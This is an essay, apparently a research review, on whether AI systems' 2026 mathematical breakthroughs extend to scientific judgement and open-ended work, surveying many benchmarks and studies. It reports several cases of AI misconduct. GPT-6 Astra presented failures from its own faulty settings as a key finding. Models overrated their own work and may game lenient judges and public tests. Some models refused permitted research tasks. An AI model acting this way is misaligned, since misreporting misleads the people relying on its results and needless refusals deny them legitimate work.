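Proposing a question or concept that mathematicians found fruitful would be better evidence of an AI's judgement than proving any existing conjecture. Computers did a little of this long before 2026. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that searched for simple rules obeyed by every network in its collection. It conjectured that the average distance between points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with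 no two directly joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Graffiti also produced many trivial conjectures, and Fajtlowicz had to invent ways to filter them out.

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of knots from others that seemed to have little to do with it. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby inferred from the network's accuracy that the properties must be connected. They formulated a conjecture about the connection themselves, and corrected it after finding that their first version was false.

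The 2026 proofs contain more ambitious inventions. On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results at once, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses one that proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the approximate methods computer scientists already use. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the AI's paper almost unreadable, but saw that it relied on a "completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information that differed from the two specialists had been using. She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code.

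This is a new mathematical object, but the model invented it to solve a problem that Khot had posed. It will count as fruitful if mathematicians use it for something else, but they are still trying to understand it.

An argument in the same OpenAI release has already passed that test. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with this argument, which he recognised as a version of Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He then started looking for a way to put them back. Within six weeks, an idea from one company's AI had contributed to another company's solution of a much more famous problem. This is the best example here of an AI-made idea proving fruitful, although it was Alpöge who recognised its use.

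In these cases, AI either suggested small conjectures or invented tools for problems that people had set. It did not propose a theory that mathematicians then took up for its own sake. *Mathematics*, an essay by a doctoral student in Proofs and Prompts (2026), predicts that AI will propose such theories once training has given it taste, but offers no evidence. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that even then, people would have to decide which mathematics matters to them.

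### From mathematics to physics and biology

The astrophysicist Adam Frank doubts that the proofs imply much for other sciences. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, written six weeks before the Riemann proof, Frank (2026) points out that people gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier attempts. He also compares mathematics to chess, because formal rules govern both. He argues that other scientists have to do experiments, that AI cannot predict what a really new experiment will reveal, and that no one can deduce from axioms that mountains or societies exist. Frank thinks scientists learn what there is to explain by living in the world, and that today's AI is bad at understanding of this kind.

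His first point is correct, and the Riemann proof does not change it. Even the newest of the famous problems discussed here is more than 20 years old. But most human scientists work on questions that somebody else asked. Andrew Wiles did not come up with Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks this shows he lacked judgement. Hardly anyone has asked AI to choose its own questions, so the proofs do not show whether it can choose good ones.

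The comparison with chess is weaker than Frank suggests, since the rules of logic determine which steps are allowed but not which are worth taking. A proof may also need an object that isn't in the problem statement, such as the code in the Unique Games proof. Go supports his argument better, because DeepMind's AlphaGo was excellent at identifying promising moves in 2016, but that ability was useless for anything except Go. General language models might transfer more from mathematics to other work, but a proof can't show whether they do.

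Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include some of physics and biology, since a model can work out what a theory predicts, or find an error in a published derivation, without laboratory work. Frank's argument applies fully only to questions that require experiment or observation.

Even the proofs that concern the physical world have this limit. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing it before its speed could become infinite. OpenAI's proof settles a question about the equations, but physicists would still need experiments to find out what water does under such extreme conditions.

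## Whether technical ability spreads to common sense and open-ended work

The sceptical argument assumes that AI systems lack judgement. This assumption would be weaker if models that get better at proofs also get better at planning a project or noticing an odd result, because developers could then improve judgement without working on it directly. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and from attempts to give models real work.

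### One factor behind most test scores

A new model usually beats its predecessor at mathematics, programming, general knowledge and trick questions all at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which the research organisation published in November 2025, measures how closely such scores move together. It uses principal component analysis. Each model has a standardised score z on each of k tests, and the method finds the weights w (whose squares must add up to 1) that make this sum vary as much as possible between models:

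G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

In Epoch's data, a single weighted sum of the test scores captured about half of their variation, which would not happen if the tests had nothing in common. The weights were all positive and fairly similar, with 0.27 for SimpleBench, the set of everyday trick questions, and 0.28 for a set of mathematics contest problems. Models that were good at contest mathematics therefore tended to be good at the trick questions too.

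The rest looked like noise, apart from a second component of borderline statistical significance. It had high weights for tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and for the hardest mathematics problems. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had focused on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Training on proofs would eventually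 improve research taste in a deep world, but in a contingent world developers would have to train taste separately, and they have no easy way to grade it.

Correlations between test scores can't by themselves show whether technical ability spreads to other kinds of work. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 for tests from the same category. But Epoch warns that release dates inflate these figures. If developers improved mathematics and poetry through separate work, and each score rose by ten points a year, the two scores would be almost perfectly correlated across models from five different years, even though neither ability had helped the other.

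One way to reduce this problem is to compare models of about the same age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this using four tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics and programming. It found that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, and then weakened.

| Period | Number of models | Variation explained by the general factor |
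|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The drop in the last period coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Such a drop would be expected if reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised some abilities more than others, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Several of the tests had also become easy by then, and when every model scores above 90%, small chance differences can hide a real correlation.

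### Training on mathematics and testing other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues studied whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They first examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made matching gains elsewhere. They then tested the question more directly by training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The copies that learned by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, whereas those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities.

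This supports the view that technical ability will spread, because the leading laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning. However, most of the other tasks also had answers that a program could grade. The experiment shows that skill can spread from one checkable task to another, but it is weaker evidence that skill can spread from proofs to judgement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing them gives a rougher idea of what happens in frontier models.

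| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 17.8% | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad mix) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra failed only about a seventh as many of the mathematics problems as Sol, but it was hardly better at design. Its large gain on AutomationBench, which tests office work, may have come from the targeted training for professional environments that OpenAI says it gave Astra, rather than from ability spreading from mathematics. The contingent explanation would predict that such gains need separate training.

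Independent testers also found that Astra's gains were uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed the model level with Sol on the broad index and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that, on Epoch's index, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-5 scores 150 on that index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a year older, scores 130. At that pace, the six points between Astra's two scores are equivalent to three or four months of progress. The gap is modest, but programming, like mathematics, is a technical subject in which answers are easy to grade. If leading in mathematics doesn't bring a lead even in programming, it is unlikely to bring good judgement automatically.

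### Games without instructions

The best evidence that AI ability has become more general is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require very little prior knowledge. ARC Prize, which makes the games, tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill, and people were able to solve every game.

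ARC Prize also counted how many actions players needed, because a program that tries everything may eventually win without understanding the game. Its baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed each level, a fairly demanding standard because it excludes those who failed. In the set-up that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

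A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. Astra scored much lower in the standard harness, where it kept only its notes, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI advertised the higher score. With no extra reasoning effort, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other, so most of the difference seems to come from memory. The other harness gave the model no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The higher score is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, and the lower one shows that it is less good at deciding what to write down.

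Progress was extremely fast under either condition. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026, four months before Astra.

Astra's notes suggest how technical skill might have helped. The model described the games in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played, recording where objects were and which actions to take in which order. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. It solved an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a technical one. Technical ability can spread this way, but the approach works best when the rules are fixed and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not regard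 it as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

A longer game gave a different result. EBR-bench has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. Human players also started badly, but the best mastered the game after five attempts, which no AI had managed, according to an Epoch statement quoted in Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. Blockworks thought that Epoch had not yet tried Astra on the game, so newer models may do better. Scientists who spend years on one problem need to learn from their mistakes more than they need to solve puzzles quickly.

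### Real tasks at a research organisation

Epoch has also tested AI agents on work its staff had already done. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho picked three such tasks and gave them to the best agents available, which failed all three.

Epoch then turned this experiment into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October edition, in which Epoch tested six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI.

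Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models were good at suggesting research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They generally did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgement or learning a style from examples.

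Astra made the most revealing mistake while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce, including its reasoning) so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Human researchers often choose bad settings too, but one who saw that more than a fifth of the runs had produced no answer would probably check the settings before drawing conclusions. An AI scientist that made this mistake in a chemistry laboratory could report a broken instrument's readings as a discovery.

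Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was more obvious. Although Epoch had supplied many examples of its style, the model crammed so much information into a chart that the message was hard to find. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Epoch had already removed basic charts from the evaluation and partly automated their production because models had become good enough at making them.

The November edition, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, so one general factor doesn't capture everything that matters in real work.

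If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model went from missing about a third of the requirements to missing fewer than a fifth, while OpenAI's best model did not improve. In research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may help explain the other failures, since a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to revise it.

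The tasks are few and all come from one organisation, and another employer might not share the tastes of Epoch's staff. But the reports come closer to open-ended research than most benchmarks do, and their graders know what good work of this kind looks like.

### Freelance projects and office files

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis, for which clients had paid professionals $144,000 in total, an average of $600 per project, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the index is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

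When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% within eight months, although The Decoder gives 16.1%. That is a rise from 6 projects to about 38. Part of the gain came from the software around the model. The testers gave newer models better tools for operating a computer and added a second agent to criticise each piece of work, because the first agent tended to overrate its own work.

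AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Models can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Forecasts that extrapolate from the length of programming tasks may therefore be of little use for other work.

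The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its results matched human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To catch this, a judge has to open the design software and inspect the 3D model, and AI is still poor at using such software.

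This failure affects training as well as measurement, because models could learn to exploit a judge that overrates work, just as they can exploit a reward model. But the same judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and training could still work if a judge can identify the better of two attempts, even when it overrates both.

Office work also requires finding out what matters. In the AA-Briefcase benchmark, a model receives thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement in only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no model met even half the requirements. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed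 details that could be found only by combining several sources, a kind of mistake that a busy manager is less likely to notice.

Scores like this exaggerate how far AI has to go, because one missed requirement spoils the whole task. If a model meets each of n requirements with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task perfectly with probability:

qⁿ

If a task has ten requirements and mistakes are independent, a model that meets each one 65% of the time would complete about 1% of tasks. At 82% it would complete 14%, and at 95% it would complete 60%. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which makes the relationship less steep. Even so, scores can stay low for a long time and then rise rapidly, as seems to be happening in freelance work.

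None of these tests covers everything a job involves. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They concluded that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Research also requires someone to define the tasks first.

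Scores on public tests can also overstate models' abilities. GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI released, covers 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, built an extended version. Five leading models scored between 79% and 86% on the original and between 58% and 65% on Mercor's version. Fable 5 scored lowest on the original and highest on Mercor's version. Some of the models had probably become better at the public test than at the work it represents, though Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its data are needed. The new tasks may also be harder, but added difficulty alone would not normally move a model from last to first.

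The newest benchmark of this kind suggests that AI ability is uneven within technical work, as well as between technical and everyday tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 very hard tasks in 11 areas, from chip design to law. The top score rose from 12% at the start of November to 19.3% by the 26th. GPT-6.2 Astra led at that point, but Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. Some models also lost points because their safety rules stopped them from attempting tasks, so the scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do.

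### Common sense and taste

Models have largely caught up on short questions about everyday life, as the SimpleBench scores show, though good models still failed harder variants of the car-wash question in July. It is less certain that better mathematical ability caused this improvement. Krakauer calculated correlations for 28 pairs of tests, and the weakest, at 0.42, was between contest mathematics and WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model works out whom or what a sentence refers to. Epoch's analysis found that SimpleBench was much more closely related to mathematics. Krakauer's figure comes mostly from older models, because developers stopped reporting WinoGrande scores, so the correlation may have become stronger since.

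Taste has been slower to improve. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, thinks its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes asking it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model researched all 35 major works on the reading list and built a website, in which Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a dull 15-week course with tests. After he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had written about it.

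Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not found any of them itself. He wonders whether he failed to say clearly what he wanted, or whether his taste differed from the model's. Those explanations are plausible for a website, but less plausible for Astra's token budget, since no researcher wants a faulty set-up reported as a result. In both cases the model was capable of doing better, but a person had to notice the problem.

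### The pace of improvement

Open-ended work is improving quickly, but probably not as quickly as mathematics. Percentages are a poor way to compare the two, because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The odds of success are better for this purpose. If p is the share of tasks that a model completes, the odds are:

p / (1 − p)

In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had set a record of 19% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Ten months later Astra scored 97.6%, which raised the odds of success about 170-fold, doubling them roughly every six weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months multiplied the odds by about seven, doubling them roughly every 12 weeks. These estimates are crude, because Astra took a revised version of the mathematics test and the freelance gain partly reflects better software. But both would have to be far off for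 open-ended work to have improved faster than mathematics.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which is not a mathematics test, improved faster than either. This suggests that ability can spread very quickly to unfamiliar tasks when they have fixed rules and a definite goal. It has spread more slowly to work in which the model must decide what the client needs, which details matter and whether its own result makes sense. Fable 5.2 meets about four-fifths of an employer's requirements, so it probably has some judgement of this kind, but less than a competent professional.

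Technical progress doesn't always improve performance on open-ended work. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm, but that month it averaged 65% on Epoch's office tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October.

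## Tests of scientific judgement

Epoch's staff could grade AI research plans because they had done similar work and knew what a good plan looked like. Scientists working on something new often don't know this, and when two of them disagree about which experiment to run, there is no answer key. Tests of scientific judgement therefore need a substitute, which can be experts' opinions, the results a model gets by acting on its own choices, or the questions that researchers went on to answer years later.

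### Grading without an answer key

*TastyBench*, a December 2025 project, divides research taste into the ability to choose a good problem and the "tactical" ability to design experiments and interpret their results. The tactical ability is much easier to test.

The most direct way to test how well a model chooses problems is to compare its choices with those of experts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. One researcher's first scores matched another's only 53% of the time, about as often as chance. Anthropic let the researchers discuss and revise their scores, kept the ones the researchers felt sure of, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, which for 92 pairs is about two standard errors better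 than guessing. A reader of *TASTE*, a post about the test on the forum LessWrong, objected that people beat chance only after discussing their answers, which the models could not do.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. In 1979, a model whose output matched the opinion of most doctors would have advised Robin Warren to ignore the bacteria in the stomach samples he was examining.

A test can avoid relying on opinion by carrying out the model's choices and measuring the results. But measuring requires an agreed goal, so people must choose the problem beforehand. To test the choice of problem, researchers can wait to see what results a model's questions lead to, or give the model only old papers and compare its questions with the research that followed. Waiting takes years, and a model given only papers up to 2020 may have later work in its training data.

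### Finding the equations of an invented world

An *ansatz* is the form physicists assume for an equation before fitting numbers to it. Most tests of automated discovery supply this form, or at least the list of variables. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) describes a test that supplies neither. The test has 80 simulated "worlds", each with randomly generated equations and one of 20 settings, such as ecology, chemical reactions or waves.

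An AI agent receives a short description of the world, a list of things it can measure, a price list for experiments and a budget. It can buy an ordinary run, start a run from unusual values, give one quantity a sudden push or hold it fixed. The measurements are noisy, and some are irrelevant. The agent then writes equations in a simple modelling language, and a separate program finds the coefficients that best fit the data. The budget is 2.5 to 4 times the cost of the experiments that would be enough for someone who knew the true equations.

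Only the agent's last set of equations counts. It has to predict experiments the agent never saw, including ones with starting values outside the permitted range, new interventions or much longer runs. The agent solves a world without randomness if its error on the hardest group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's own variation.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, conventional programs for finding equations solved 14 between them, while Astra solved 39.

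In one ecology world, the agent could measure two populations and control the supply of a nutrient. The populations affected each other only through two hidden stores of food. Each population grew on one store, which the other depleted. The obvious guess is that the populations compete directly, but an experiment can distinguish the two explanations. Suddenly adding animals to one population slows the other's growth at once if they compete directly, but gradually, as the food store runs down, if they compete through food.

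Astra bought assays, which reveal the value of a hidden quantity at one moment, and established that there were exactly two hidden quantities. As the data came in, it fitted models with one store and with two, and it submitted a model with an error of 0.091, just under the limit of 0.1. But the model's equations differed from the true ones about which population depleted which store. The test scores predictions, so the model passed even though it would have given an ecologist the wrong answer about what each species was eating.

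DeepSeek v4.1 Flash failed in an ecology world in an instructive way. It revised its first model and reduced the error on the data it had bought by 76%, while the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The first model contained a term that kept the second population, b, from growing too large. The revision replaced it, so that at the lowest nutrient supply the population changed at this rate:

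db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The rate is negative when b is small but positive when b is above 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97. Above that threshold, the population grows without limit. In DeepSeek's runs at that supply, b never reached 0.97, so its data didn't show the problem. One hidden test used a different supply, for which the threshold was 1.8, and started the population at about 7.3.

To find out why agents failed, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data from each of the 490 failed attempts.

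| What happened with the true equations | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| They passed the hidden tests | 268 |
| They passed only if the fitting began from the true coefficients | 180 |
| They failed, because the data were insufficient | 42 |

In 268 cases, then, the agent had enough data but missed the structure. The 180 cases are harder to interpret, because an agent that guessed the right equations might have seen a poor fit and dropped them. A comparison between agents also suggests that failing agents usually had enough data but missed the structure. In worlds that Astra solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when the researchers fitted them to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to Astra's data.

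Agents often noticed that something was missing but couldn't work out how it acted. Yang and colleagues argued that present models are weak at devising variables that a problem leaves out, but these results suggest that the difficulty often comes later. In 18 worlds with hidden quantities, 69 of the agents' 162 final models had the right number of them, but only 8 of the 69 passed, about the same proportion as among the rest. When four agents repeated these worlds with every hidden quantity measured for them, they succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 before.

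Ji and colleagues did not test any people, so it is unclear how solving 60% of the worlds compares with what a good scientist would achieve. The agents also could not write their own analysis code, which a scientist would do.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They gave both groups the same eight problems in AI research and allowed each participant 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

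The problems are secret to keep them out of training data, but the paper describes one that the researchers did not use. The participant has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion to train a small language model in nine languages. All nine count equally towards the score, but the collection contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The participant must also decide whether to repeat the Zulu text, how often, and which web pages are too poor to use.

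Participants, both people and models, described their experiments in words, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs. The agent was not allowed to fill in important missing details, try its own variations or suggest what a result meant, and it reported a failure if a description was too vague. This kept programming skill from influencing the scores. It doesn't seem to have held the models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it planned the experiments and wrote the code itself.

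The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25.

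Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level much sooner, but its final scores, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, were only 14% higher than theirs. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions for originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the result gives the sceptics little support. The problems reward combining known methods skilfully, which is what most researchers do most of the time.

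The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest experts first measured how much their scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

It is unclear how far the result applies beyond AI research. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, a laboratory that needed 100 tests and eight years for one success would need only about 43 tests and 3.6 years if AI chose the tests 2.3 times as efficiently. But scoring a solution in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, whereas a biologist may wait months for an ambiguous result. In four of the problems, the scoring method was hidden from two models, as it usually is from scientists studying nature, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the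 drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison still knew how their work would be scored. But it suggests that the models' success depends partly on having a clear score.

### Questions and projects from the natural sciences

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Specialists began with research projects that interested them and identified 43 recurring tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They assembled 1,125 questions about these tasks.

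The best scores on the test were 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. The gap suggests that exam results overstate how useful a model is in research, but it is poor evidence about judgement because the test's questions have definite answers and no scientists took it for comparison. Scores also varied greatly within a field. GPT-5 got 85% of the questions right on planning a molecule's synthesis, but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum.

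The second part of the evaluation comes closer to testing judgement. In eight projects, a model proposed candidates, a computer program assessed them, and the model used the results to propose better ones. One project was to find, among 1.37 million metal compounds, the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found it within 100 suggestions, although they had done badly on questions about such compounds. In synthesis planning, by contrast, models that answered questions about individual reactions well often failed to put together a valid route of several steps, and GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, did best.

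A model can therefore search well without knowing the details, or know them and still be unable to plan, so any test of judgement that consists of separate questions may be misleading. In these projects, however, people still chose the goal and supplied the program that measured success.

Song and colleagues concluded that larger models and longer reasoning were bringing diminishing returns in science. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn found an acceleration that began just as Song and colleagues' paper appeared, though on different tasks. Scores have also risen since then on AstaBench, another test of AI agents on scientific work. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports substantial but uneven gains in the top scores, with Claude Opus 4.7 leading at 58%.

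### Comparing AI's questions with later research

In the three tests above, people chose the problems. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, August 2026) tests whether AI can choose them. A system receives only papers published before a certain date and writes research questions. Once the questions are fixed, a language model compares them with later papers to decide whether scientists answered them, made some progress or ignored them. The test covers the atmospheres of planets around other stars, with a cutoff at the end of 2020.

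The most striking example is a question about the planet HD 209458 b. It asked whether the planet's atmosphere really contained unusually little water, as a 2017 study had inferred, or whether that result was an artefact of the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had found an amount consistent with the Sun's composition. The question is weaker evidence of the AI's foresight than it seems, because the AI's original version took the low water level for granted, and people who knew the later literature reworded it before the questions were finalised.

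A larger comparison used 125 questions from each of four methods. One method was to ask GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the most valuable open questions. Two others used a simple program to search for pairs of papers with conflicting claims about the same object, such as whether a planet's atmosphere contained a certain molecule. GPT-4.1 turned each conflict into a question in one of these methods, and a fixed template was used in the other. The last method was to pick papers at random and ask whether their results would hold up.

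| Source of the questions | Later papers dealt with the topic | Answered | Later papers refuted the assumption behind the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Disagreements, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random papers, worded by a template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 on its own was good at naming topics that scientists would work on, but its questions were so broad that later papers rarely settled them. Its 15% is not clearly better than the 11% for random papers. It did much better when a program directed it where to look. This partly supports the view that technical methods can replace judgement, since searching thousands of papers for contradictions is a technical task.

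GPT-4.1's training data might have included the later papers, so Mao repeated the comparison with cutoffs in 2010, 2015 and 2024. The results were similar even for the 2024 cutoff, although most of the work published after it could not have been in the training data. Scientists had answered 32% of the questions that combined disagreements and GPT-4.1's wording, and 16% of those from GPT-4.1 alone.

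The grading is the study's greatest weakness. Two people labelled 90 of the questions independently, and Mao measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where p is the share of identical labels and e is the share expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people gave the same label about 42% of the time, when chance would produce about 30%, so κ was only 0.17. The AI judge also labelled too many questions as having received attention. It did so for one question in five even when the researcher deliberately gave it papers retrieved for a different question. The percentages in the table are therefore unreliable, although two other AI judges also ranked the combined method above GPT-4.1 alone.

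The study also used a single prompt and a model more than a year older than the best ones now available. The fact that scientists answered a question doesn't show that it was worth asking. Mao has fixed another 200 questions to compare with papers from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have read those papers, but the results won't be available before 2031.

### Where the results differ

The four studies leave different decisions to the AI.

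| Study | What people supply | What the AI decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Problem and score | Which experiments to run | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |
| Song and colleagues, projects | Goal and a program that assesses candidates | Which candidates to try | Strong in some projects, weak in others |
| Ji and colleagues | Possible measurements and a language for equations | Which experiments to run and what form the equations take | Best model solved 60% of worlds |
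| Mao | Past papers | Which question to ask | GPT-4.1 alone not clearly better than random papers |

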